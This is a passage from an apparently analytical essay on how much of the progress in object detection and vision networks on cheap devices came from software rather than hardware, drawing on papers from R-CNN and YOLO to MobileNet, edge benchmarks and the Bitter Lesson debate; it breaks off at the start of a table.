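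*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, a detector that reduced the number of windows the network had to process. R-CNN first ran Selective Search, an older program that merges neighbouring patches of similar pixels and proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It then stretched or squeezed each region to 227 by 227 pixels and ran it through a network much like AlexNet. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for a popular earlier method based on edge directions. It took 13 seconds per picture on a GPU and 53 on an ordinary processor, so the GPU made it only about four times faster.

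Many of the 2,000 regions overlap, so the network repeated the same sums on the same pixels. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) removed most of this repetition by running the network's convolutions, the sliding sums that make up most of its layers, once over the whole picture. For each region, it cuts the matching rectangle out of the result, shrinks it to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and passes only this grid through the last few layers. With VGG-16, a larger network from 2014, R-CNN took 47 seconds per picture on an Nvidia K40 GPU and Fast R-CNN took 0.32 seconds.

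All 2,000 regions still went through the last layers, which took 45% of the running time. One of those layers multiplies its input by a table of 25,088 by 4,096 numbers, or about 103 million. Girshick replaced the table with two smaller ones that have 30 million numbers in total and give nearly the same result. This and a similar change to the next layer cut the running time to 0.22 seconds and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

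The 0.32 seconds leaves out Selective Search, which took about 1.5 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a small network that reuses the convolutions the detector has already computed. This network scores nine boxes of different sizes and shapes at each of about 2,400 positions, removes near-duplicates and passes on the best 300, all in about 10 milliseconds. The detector's last layers also became faster, because they had 300 regions to process instead of 2,000.

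| Detector | Time per picture | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 47 seconds | 66.0% |
| Fast R-CNN with Selective Search | 1.83 seconds | 66.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.198 seconds | 69.9% |

All three detectors used VGG-16, the same training photographs and a K40 GPU, so nearly all of the 240-fold gain comes from the algorithm. Girshick had overclocked the K40, but that makes little difference compared with a 240-fold gain.

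The last step, from Fast R-CNN to Faster R-CNN, was smaller than it looks. Ren and colleagues admit that the comparison is unequal, because Selective Search ran on an ordinary processor and could have been rewritten for the GPU. EdgeBoxes, another program for proposing regions, took 0.2 seconds and was just as accurate in a test with a smaller network. With EdgeBoxes, Fast R-CNN would have taken about half a second per picture, and Faster R-CNN would have been less than three times as fast, instead of nine.

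### Looking once

Faster R-CNN processed five pictures a second with VGG-16, which was too slow for video. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) dropped the separate search for regions. Their detector, YOLO, divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, a confidence score for each box, and a probability for each of 20 kinds of object. In a single pass, the network produces 1,470 numbers describing 98 boxes.

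Because each cell can predict only one kind of object, YOLO has trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. It also places boxes imprecisely, and makes more errors of this kind than of all other kinds combined. But it mistakes background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, probably because it processes the whole image at once.

The next table shows detector speeds on one GPU, Nvidia's original GTX Titan X. These detectors were trained on more photographs than those in the previous table. The figures come from Redmon and colleagues and from *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), which introduced YOLOv2.

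| Detector | Frames a second | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN | 0.5 | 70.0% |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 | 7 | 73.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet | 5 | 76.4% |
| YOLO with VGG-16 | 21 | 66.4% |
| YOLO | 45 | 63.4% |
| Fast YOLO, a smaller version | 155 | 52.7% |
| SSD300, another single-pass detector | 46 | 74.3% |
| YOLOv2, pictures 288 pixels across | 91 | 69.0% |
| YOLOv2, pictures 416 pixels across | 67 | 76.8% |
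| YOLOv2, pictures 544 pixels across | 40 | 78.6% |

YOLO was 6.4 times as fast as Faster R-CNN. With both detectors using VGG-16, predicting everything in one pass made detection three times as fast and lowered accuracy by seven points. Replacing VGG-16 with a lighter network made YOLO another 2.1 times as fast and lowered accuracy by three more points.

YOLOv2 more than recovered the lost accuracy. Redmon and Farhadi trained it on larger pictures, added batch normalisation, borrowed the idea of starting from a set of standard boxes, and chose five box shapes by grouping the boxes in the training photographs. They also changed the picture size every few steps during training, so one trained network works at many sizes. A user with a slow chip can shrink the pictures and accept lower accuracy without retraining.

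Faster R-CNN ran at 5 frames a second on the K40 and 7 on the Titan X, which suggests that the newer GPU was about 1.4 times as fast for this work. Speed rose about 4,300-fold from R-CNN on the K40 to YOLOv2 at its smallest size on the Titan X. The two systems are about equally accurate after allowing for the extra training photographs, which alone raised Fast R-CNN's accuracy by about three points. On a logarithmic scale, hardware then accounts for only 4% of the speedup. Even if chips had doubled in speed every 18 months over those three years, hardware would account for about 15%.

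Software's share is far larger than studies of other fields found, mainly because the starting point, R-CNN, was so inefficient. Redmon and colleagues list a GPU version of the older edge-based method that could already detect many kinds of object at 30 frames a second, but its mean average precision was only 26.1%. R-CNN was much more accurate but slower, and its successors regained the lost speed within three years.

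Later single-pass detectors kept improving, though by smaller factors. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) reports 51 milliseconds per picture on a Titan X, compared with 198 for RetinaNet, which is about equally accurate. Different groups time their detectors on GPUs of different ages, so *YOLOv4* (2020) compares them separately on three generations of Nvidia hardware.

Detectors also spent some of the remaining time on work outside the network. They usually predict several boxes for the same object, and a final step called non-maximum suppression discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. In *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016), this step ran on the CPU and took about 40 milliseconds, which limited even the fastest detectors to 25 frames a second regardless of the GPU's speed.

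### Networks that need fewer operations

The detectors above ran on GPUs that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. For phones, researchers also had to shrink the network, and most of the reduction came from changing the convolution.

A convolution takes a stack of *M* grids of numbers, called channels, and produces *N* new ones. Suppose each grid has *D* by *D* positions. Every output value is a weighted sum over a small window of *K* by *K* positions in all *M* input channels, which takes *K*² × *M* multiply-and-add pairs. There are *N* × *D*² output values, so the total is

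*K*² × *M* × *N* × *D*².

A depthwise separable convolution splits this work into two steps.

1. The depthwise step slides one *K* by *K* filter over each input channel separately, which takes *K*² × *M* × *D*² pairs.
2. The pointwise step makes each output value from the *M* numbers at a single position, which takes *M* × *N* × *D*² pairs.

Adding the two steps and dividing by the cost of the ordinary convolution gives

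1/*N* + 1/*K*².

In a layer with 3 by 3 windows, 256 input and output channels, and 14 by 14 grids, an ordinary convolution needs 115.6 million multiply-add pairs. Replacing it with a depthwise step (0.45 million) and a pointwise step (12.8 million) reduces the total by a factor of 8.7. With 64 output channels the factor is 7.9, and with 3 by 3 windows it is always below 9.

An ordinary convolution can weight every position in every channel independently, while a separable one has to combine positions first and channels afterwards. A network built from separable layers is therefore a little less accurate than an ordinary network of the same shape, but it needs so many fewer operations that its designers can add layers or channels. MobileNet, a 2017 network from Google designed for phones, uses separable convolutions in nearly all its layers. It scores 70.6% on ImageNet with 1.14 billion operations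 per picture, while GoogLeNet from 2014 scores 69.8% with 3 billion.

In the example above, the pointwise step accounts for 97% of the remaining computation. ShuffleNet, also from 2017, reduces the computation in that step by dividing the channels into groups and combining channels only within each group. It then shuffles the channels between groups so that information can still spread through the network. EfficientNet (2019) also uses depthwise layers, and it enlarges the depth, width and image size of a basic design together in fixed proportions.

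One way to measure the progress is to hold the cost fixed and watch accuracy rise. Desislavov and colleagues list networks that need roughly as many operations per picture as AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Billions of operations per picture | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.42 | 56.5% |
| ZFNet | 2013 | 2.34 | 60.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 1.14 | 70.6% |
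| MobileNetV2, wider version | 2018 | 1.18 | 74.7% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 79.1% |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 81.5% |

The share of wrong first guesses fell by more than half in seven years, with almost the same computation per frame. NoisyStudent-B1 is EfficientNet-B1 trained with extra pictures. The extra data and training computation account for the last 2.4 percentage points of the improvement and add no computation on the camera.

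The other way to measure progress is to hold accuracy fixed and track how many operations a network needs. Hernandez and Brown report that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy five years later with 18 times fewer operations per picture, a halving about every 15 months. EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50 three and a half years later with 10 times fewer, a halving about every 13 months. They caution that they have far fewer data points for inference than for training. Both rates are similar to the 16-month halving they measured for training, but this might be a coincidence, since most of the training gain came from needing fewer passes through the photographs.

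### Dividing five years of credit

The AlexNet camera described earlier needs about 43 billion operations a second at 30 frames a second. An 18-fold cut brings that down to about 2.4 billion. If the code still reaches a quarter of the chip's peak speed, the chip needs a peak of about 9.5 billion FLOPS instead of 170 billion. At the invented price of a dollar per billion FLOPS, the chip would cost $9.50 instead of $170.

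Chips also improved over those five years, and software's share of the combined gain depends on how fast:

| Assumed hardware progress | Hardware gain in five years | Software gain | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year | 3.7 | 18 | 69% |
| Doubling every 18 months | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| A thousandfold in ten years | 32 | 18 | 46% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's older estimate for the speed per dollar of general GPUs, and is probably the fairest for a cheap camera. The last row uses Dally's figure for Nvidia's data-centre chips, which counts all the gains from shorter number formats as hardware progress. For EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, software's share is 71% under the first assumption and 59% under the second.

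Using AlexNet as the baseline may overstate the gain from software. Its designers wanted to win a contest and had no reason to limit the computation per image, so an engineer in 2012 might have achieved some of the 18-fold gain just by trying. On the other hand, AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which tends to make the measured software gain smaller.

### Why operation counts mispredict speed

A network with 18 times fewer operations usually doesn't run 18 times faster, although these shares were calculated as if it did. This is partly because the layers with the fewest operations use the chip inefficiently. In an ordinary convolution, the chip uses each number it fetches in many multiplications. A depthwise filter is applied to only one channel, so the chip does little arithmetic for each number fetched, and its circuits are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

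Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven networks for 40 passes through the same 10,000 ImageNet photographs on two Nvidia P100 GPUs. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which relies on 7-by-7 depthwise filters, needs 8.9 billion operations per picture, and ViT-B/32, a transformer, needs 8.7 billion. Yet ConvNeXt-Tiny took nearly four times as long to train and used 3.1 times as much energy. It also took longer than another transformer that needs almost four times as many operations. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to memory traffic, citing earlier measurements of depthwise layers.

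Operation counts still predicted energy use fairly well across all seven networks, with a correlation of 0.85. The experiment measured training and ran each network only once. The smallest network processed only about 100 training images a second on two GPUs, so the measured times probably include much work outside the network, such as loading images.

The effect also depends on the chip. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* collects speeds for MobileNetV2 and the much heavier ResNet-50 on three cheap accelerators, and MobileNetV2 is faster by very different factors:

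| Device | MobileNetV2, frames a second | ResNet-50, frames a second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Coral USB stick | 333 | 24 | 14 |
| Nvidia Jetson Nano board | 83 | 35 | 2.4 |
| Hailo-8 accelerator | 2,597 | 1,372 | 1.9 |

The ratio of operations is the same in every row, so operation counts can't predict all three results. ResNet-50's parameters probably don't fit in the Coral stick's on-chip memory, so the stick has to keep fetching them from the computer.

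If a small network used its chip only a third as efficiently as AlexNet did, the 18-fold saving would shrink to sixfold. Software's share of the gain over the five years would then be 58% if hardware improved 1.3-fold a year, or 44% if it doubled every 18 months. The one-third assumption could be too pessimistic for phones, because chip makers have since designed circuits for these layers.

The code that runs a network can matter as much as the network's design. The survey reports tests of a small network, MCUNet, on an STM32H743, a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of fast memory. A general-purpose program from Google that reads a description of the network and carries it out step by step took 596 milliseconds per picture. TinyEngine, which generates code for a specific network in advance, took 25 milliseconds and gave the same answers. A larger version of MCUNet ran out of memory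 with Google's program but ran in 463 milliseconds with TinyEngine.

A single step can also slow down a detector. *YOLO26* (2026) reports that many earlier versions of YOLO used a function called softmax to calculate the edges of each box. Softmax takes little time on a large GPU, but it is hard to convert to the 8-bit arithmetic of phone and drone chips, where it can take up much of the running time. The YOLO26 detector does without both this step and non-maximum suppression.

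### What cheap devices could do in late 2026

The best evidence on current speeds comes from tests of object detectors on small boards. The accuracies below are measured on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. COCO's score is stricter than PASCAL VOC's because it also rewards precisely placed boxes. On COCO, YOLOv2 scores 44.0% by the VOC rule and 21.6% by the stricter one. The figures are from the survey, which took the first four from *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Object Detection on Edge Computing Devices* (Alqahtani, Cheema and Toosi, 2024) and the rest from the accelerator's maker.

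| Device | Detector | Mean average precision | Frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Coral stick | SSDLite-MobileDet | 30% | 67 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-8 | YOLOv8n | 32% | 13 |
| Jetson Nano | EfficientDet-Lite2 | 32% | 8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientDet-Lite2 | 32% | 34 |
| Desktop PC with Hailo-8 | YOLOv8n | 36% | 1,036 |
| Desktop PC with Hailo-8 | YOLO26n | 37% | 161 |

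Two of these devices process 30 frames a second at around 30% accuracy, a score YOLOv2 didn't reach on a much larger GPU in 2016. The 8-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 launched at $80 in 2023, and a Coral stick has typically cost about $60, so a computer that can do this has cost around $140. Nvidia priced its Jetson Orin Nano developer kit at $249 in late 2024.

The same Hailo-8 chip runs YOLOv8n 78 times faster in a PC than on a Raspberry Pi. The survey attributes the gap to the work left to the Pi's own processor, such as non-maximum suppression, and to the time spent moving data between that processor and the chip. The maker's benchmark may also leave out steps that Alqahtani and colleagues timed. The last two rows show that newer detectors are not always faster. YOLO26n is one point more accurate than YOLOv8n but runs less than a sixth as fast on this chip.

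A Raspberry Pi is much slower without an accelerator. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) tested twelve versions of YOLO on a Raspberry Pi 5's processor, using them to spot dead fish in tanks. The smallest versions ran at just over 6 frames a second and the larger ones at 1 to 3. YOLO26n was 11.9% faster than its predecessor, YOLO11n, though its maker advertises a gain of up to 43%. Without a fan, the board overheated within minutes and slowed down.

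Six frames a second is enough to detect dead fish, but inspecting a conveyor belt takes more. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Coral stick that checks live video for damage at 25 frames a second. It shrinks each picture to 320 by 320 pixels and takes 70 to 90 milliseconds from camera to result. Accelerators can add a lot of speed. In an earlier comparison cited in *Benchmarking Edge Computing Devices for Grape Bunches and Trunks Detection* (2022), one small detector ran at 4 frames a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, 16 on a Jetson Nano and 55 on a Coral stick, though with different number formats.

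Alqahtani and colleagues ran the same detectors on the two Jetson boards, which allows a rough comparison of old and new hardware. The Orin Nano's peak is 34 trillion operations a second, about 70 times the older Jetson Nano's 472 billion, though the newer figure probably uses a shorter number format. The detectors themselves sped up much less, by about 10 times for YOLOv8m, the heaviest one tested, and 2.4 times for SSD-MobileNetV1, an older one. Light detectors probably gain less because fixed work, such as preparing the picture, takes up more of their time. Nvidia launched the Jetson Nano kit at $99 in 2019, and the Orin Nano kit costs $249, so the newer kit offers roughly the same speed per dollar for the lightest detectors and about four times as much for the heaviest.

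Suppose a camera allows 52 milliseconds per frame, the time the old detector needs on the old board. The table gives the best accuracy within that limit for SSD-MobileNetV1 and for the newer EfficientDet-Lite family:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 16% | 16% |
| EfficientDet-Lite | 23% | 32% |

Shapley averaging attributes 72% of the 16-point gain to the newer software and 28% to the newer board. This split understates the hardware's contribution, because SSD-MobileNetV1 has only one size in these tests and can't use the time that the faster board saves. A larger detector of the same age would have gained some accuracy. Still, the top row shows that a faster chip improves accuracy only when there is a network that uses the extra speed.

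Microcontrollers are cheaper still, and they can now match AlexNet's accuracy, but not yet at live-video speed. According to the survey, a version of ProxylessNAS, another small network, classifies 56.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly on the STM32H743, almost exactly AlexNet's score. It takes 176 milliseconds per picture, or nearly 6 frames a second. To reach 30 frames a second, or 33 milliseconds per picture, the chip has to run a smaller network on pictures of 48 by 48 pixels, and accuracy falls to 40.4%. At 15 frames a second, it can reach 49.9%.

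The processor core in that microcontroller runs at no more than 480 MHz, a lower clock speed than that of the 700 MHz PC on which Viola and Jones found faces in 2001. A PC of that time could probably have run a network that recognised objects about as well as AlexNet, several times a second, but nobody knew the design or parameters of such a network. Finding them took more photographs and computing power than laboratories had in 2001.

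Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, are much harder to run on every frame. They produce an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and typically have to read all their parameters from memory for each. A hypothetical small model with a billion 8-bit parameters would have to read 300 billion bytes a second to answer with ten words on each of 30 frames a second. That is about two fifths of what the memory of a P100 data-centre GPU can deliver, and far more than a Raspberry Pi's can. A cheap device can still use such a model by running a detector on every frame and asking the larger model about only the few pictures that matter.

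## Do better algorithms themselves depend on more computing power?

A PC of 2001 could probably have run a network as accurate as AlexNet, but nobody then had the computing power to find one. This complicates the estimates so far, which treat hardware and software as separate causes. If people needed faster computers to discover a better algorithm, or if the algorithm beats older ones only on large computers, some of the gain credited to software also depended on hardware.

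### Large computers that make small networks

Developers can use more computation in training so that inference needs less. Moravec anticipated this in a paper he submitted in December 1997. He expected computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to work through large sets of training examples and condense the results into efficient programs. The factory would then copy the programs into many robots with modest processors, whereas each animal has to learn for itself.

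Distillation is one way of doing this. Developers train a large, accurate network, then train a small one to reproduce its outputs, and put only the small one in the camera. A person gives a photograph of a husky a single label, but the large network scores every category, for example 70% husky, 25% malamute and 5% wolf (invented figures). From these scores, the small network learns which categories look alike as well as which one is right, so it learns more from each picture. The large network can also score pictures that nobody has labelled.

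Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that distillation and "overtraining" cut the computation needed for inference about tenfold for every 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation. Overtraining means training a small network on more data than its size would normally justify.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many devices will run the network. Training on one picture takes about three times as much computation as inference on it, so 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs take as much as inference on about 346 million pictures. A camera running at 30 frames a second processes that many in 133 days. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much computation on training to make a network that needs a tenth as much computation per picture. A single camera would take 40 years to save the extra computation,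 but 1,000 cameras would do it in 15 days.

Architecture search also uses large computers to make small networks. A program proposes designs, trains each one at least briefly, measures its accuracy and often its speed, and uses the results to choose what to try next. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) lists EfficientNet among the networks that came from such searches, and EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50's accuracy with a tenth of the operations per picture. In a made-up example, a search that trained 1,000 candidates for 90 passes each through the training pictures would use as much computation as running one of them on a camera for 365 years. If the winner needed half the operations of the network it replaced, 10,000 cameras would save that much computation in two weeks. In practice, developers reduce the computation by training candidates for less time or on fewer pictures.

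Measuring progress by operations per frame means crediting all of such a saving to software, although the developer achieved it partly by using computation in training. Prices have a similar problem. The price of reaching a fixed score with language models has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and Tadepalli notes that these figures include savings from distillation and overtraining as well as cheaper chips. A hobbyist who downloads a trained network doesn't pay for the computing used to produce it.

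### Methods that pay off at large scale

Some algorithms have a larger advantage when developers train them with more computation. To see why, suppose that an old method's error falls in proportion to C^−a as the training computation C grows, and a new method's error falls faster, in proportion to C^−b. Leaving out constant factors, the new method matches the old one using only C^(a/b) operations, so its advantage is

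C ÷ C^(a/b) = C^(1 − a/b).

If a/b is 0.8, the advantage quadruples each time the computation grows 1,000-fold. If a and b are equal, the advantage stays the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the LSTM and the transformer in language models. They estimate that the transformer needed about 77 times less computation than the LSTM at the scale of 2017. For 2023 they estimate 352 times less, even for a transformer trained under an older, less efficient rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of text. The newer rule also helps more at large scale. It gives results similar to the older rule's at the sizes on which researchers first tested the two, but the results diverge at larger sizes.

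| Change in language models, 2012–2023 | Gain in training efficiency | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 | No |
| Total | 3,360 | |

The changes that grow with scale account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 6,930-fold total gain and a 2,700-fold scale-dependent gain, figures that probably come from an earlier version of the study. Either way, only a 2.6-fold gain is independent of scale.

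These results change how to interpret a widely used estimate from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 language models and found that the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct implies a halving about every 11 months, which is within that interval. But the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale implies a halving only about every eight years.

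Eight years is too pessimistic for a small developer, since the transformer also beat the LSTM in small tests. For a training run of 10^16 operations, about a fiftieth of what AlexNet needed, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave perhaps a 20-fold gain. At that rate, the computing power needed halves about every two and a half years, and the gain is less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in a decade. The 8-month figure therefore applies to developers at the frontier, whose training budgets grew about fourfold a year, and not to somebody who kept the same computer.

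The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation, because the largest transformer the team trained in these tests had only 29 million parameters. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the estimated difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

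The evidence from vision shows much less dependence on scale, at least for the switch to transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much training computation as ResNets to reach the same performance. Hybrids of the two did slightly better than pure transformers at small computing budgets, but the difference disappeared in larger models.

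Later work reduced even that advantage. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a family of convolutional networks on a very large set of labelled pictures, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. The networks matched the published results of vision transformers with comparable training budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* also reports that, after training on a large dataset, well-designed convolutional networks are as good as transformers of similar size and run slightly faster.

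One likely reason for the difference is that the LSTM was a weaker starting point. It reads text one piece at a time and carries information forward from earlier pieces, while a convolutional network processes the whole picture at once. However, vision has other methods that depend on scale, such as residual connections and normalisation, which did not help Karpathy's small digit reader.

### Computing power for experiments

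Researchers also need computers to find out which ideas work. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) lists this as one of the links between hardware and software, because faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in the same time.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing it takes to develop better algorithms for language models. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers had published details of their training. For each innovation, he used the original paper to work out the total number of operations in its experiments and the peak speed of the hardware. The table gives four examples, with operations expressed as multiples of AlexNet's training run, which took about 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

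| Innovation | What it does | Operations, in AlexNet training runs | Hardware speed (trillion FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments of words | 18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Replaces the LSTM | 82 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Rearranges a transformer's arithmetic to suit GPU memory | 1,270 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many GPUs | Almost none | 50,000 |

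Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the answers were as good. But testing them still required large machines. ZeRO, for example, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 Nvidia H100 chips, though only briefly.

For the other innovations, the computation used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips therefore account for about a third of the growth in hardware speed, and larger budgets for the rest.

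These are the amounts that researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett estimates that half of the innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s, and suggests that researchers with less computing power would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. But his totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, the earlier research that each idea depended on, and much of the later testing at larger scale.

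Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, cited by Tadepalli, got opposite answers on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, depending on which computing they counted. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is above 1 when one readily replaces the other and 0 when both have to grow together. It was 2.58 when they counted all research computing and about zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

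Experiments on small vision networks need far less computing than these. An H100 working at a quarter of its peak speed could in principle repeat AlexNet's training, which took five or six days in 2012, in 33 minutes. It could complete about 44 runs in a day, which would have taken AlexNet's two GPUs about eight months. Vision researchers can therefore test many more ideas than they could in 2012, but when old and new networks are compared on the same chip, any resulting improvement is counted entirely as software progress.

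Operations per picture fell 18-fold from AlexNet to ShuffleNet, which gave software 69% of the credit, assuming chips improved 1.3-fold a year. But some of that gain may have required more computing power for training and experiments. If half of it did, on a logarithmic scale, and that half is split evenly between computing and software, as the Shapley value does, software's share falls to roughly 52%. The "half" is a guess, and some of the extra computing came from larger budgets rather than better chips.

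### Chips that favour some algorithms

The available chips can also influence which algorithms researchers pursue. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks for vision are a good example, because they became competitive only on GPUs, which companies had developed for another purpose. An idea that needed just as much arithmetic of a different kind would not have had this advantage.

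Hooker also discusses capsule networks, a design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Ordinary processors run the unusual operations in these networks reasonably well, but GPUs and TPUs, which specialise in multiplying large matrices, run them slowly. Slower experiments may put researchers off such a design, so its accuracy may lag simply because fewer people have worked on it. Hooker expects this problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because straying from the popular methods will cost more.

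Tselepi and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about programs that generate images. They trace four families of model between 2013 and 2024 and argue that researchers moved from one to the next to get better pictures, and that chip makers adapted afterwards. Their best example is the move to diffusion models in 2020. Earlier generators made an image in one pass through the network, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over tens or hundreds of passes. Researchers adopted diffusion although it made image generation much slower on the chips they had. Nvidia added circuits designed for transformers only in 2022, five years after Google researchers introduced the transformer.

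These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tselepi and colleagues write that GPUs supported the early image generators because the models were small enough to fit in a GPU's memory and their arithmetic happened to suit the hardware, which is close to what Hooker means by winning the lottery. Their history also covers only models that became successful, so it can't show how often researchers abandoned a design because it ran too slowly.

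For live video on cheap devices, algorithms and chips have influenced each other. YOLO26's designers adapted their model to the chips, and chip makers adapted their hardware to depthwise convolutions. A slow operation matters more here than in a data centre, because a detector must process each frame in time to be useful, whereas an image generator can take several seconds.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

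The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton writes that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and simpler methods that can use much more computation, such as search and learning, overtake these programs. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan their projects as if its price were fixed.

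Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision researchers looked for edges or "generalized cylinders" (shapes made by sweeping an outline along a line), or used SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing small patches of a picture. Modern networks use only convolution and a few kinds of invariance, such as responding the same way when an object moves across the picture, and they perform much better. R-CNN's large lead over the older detector based on edge directions fits this account well.

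The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the work. People designed the convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He writes that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's layers, plan its training and label its pictures, which he considers another way of building in human knowledge.

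The layer used earlier to explain separable convolutions has 256 input and output channels on grids of 14 by 14. As an ordinary convolution with 3 by 3 windows, it has about 590,000 parameters, because it uses the same numbers at every position. If it instead connected every input value to every output value separately, it would have 2.5 billion parameters, over 4,000 times as many, and would need 22 times as much arithmetic per picture.

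Brooks also says that networks lack some of the knowledge people have. People recognise a red stop sign in almost any light, but one network trained for driving classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He thinks researchers should count all the resources a method uses, including those for training and the power needed to run it. He estimates that the computers in self-driving cars use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

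The two men mostly disagree about how to describe the same history, but one of their differences is testable. A convolutional network has more knowledge about pictures built into it than a vision transformer. If that knowledge eventually held a method back, convolutional networks should fall behind transformers as training compute grows. In tests by Smith and colleagues, they did not. This supports Brooks, but only for one very general piece of built-in knowledge. It is little evidence for building in more specific knowledge, such as rules about edges.

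According to a post from a Brown University laboratory (2026), the bitter lesson has held in computer vision for some time, but systems that work directly with 3D data have needed surprisingly few examples. A system that generates 3D objects learned from fewer than a million objects, and a model for medical CT scans can learn from 150,000 scans. If this holds up, choosing better data could replace some of the computation, but the post says the effect still needs to be measured.

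Live video on a given chip is a special case because the frame rate fixes the amount of computation available for each frame. Sutton himself says that if computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. This may be why human design has remained valuable, from Dickmanns's model of the road to the depthwise convolution in small networks. But the computation available for training is not fixed, so developers of cheap devices can still benefit from large computers through distillation and architecture search.

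### If chips stopped improving

If hardware stayed as it is, then on Sutton's account researchers would go back to building knowledge into their systems, and progress would level off after some early gains. Brooks's account implies that progress could continue for longer, because people would keep improving designs, training data and specialised code, as they do now.

Experiments on language models suggest that some progress would continue without more computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested a combination of methods that work at any scale on small models of two sizes, and found that it made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The paper also compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with a Meta model of similar or slightly lower quality, which took 30.8 million on faster chips. That comparison is rough because the two models differed in many ways and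 some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

Developers could still buy more of the same chips, and those who already had many would have an advantage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a new algorithm may improve small and large models equally, or it may help more at large scale, in which case a company with a huge budget gains more from it than a company with a small one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress that this question tends to mix together. Efficiency means doing an existing task with less computation, and capability means doing tasks that AI could not do before. The paper brings together four estimates of efficiency gains on fixed tasks:

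| What is measured | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
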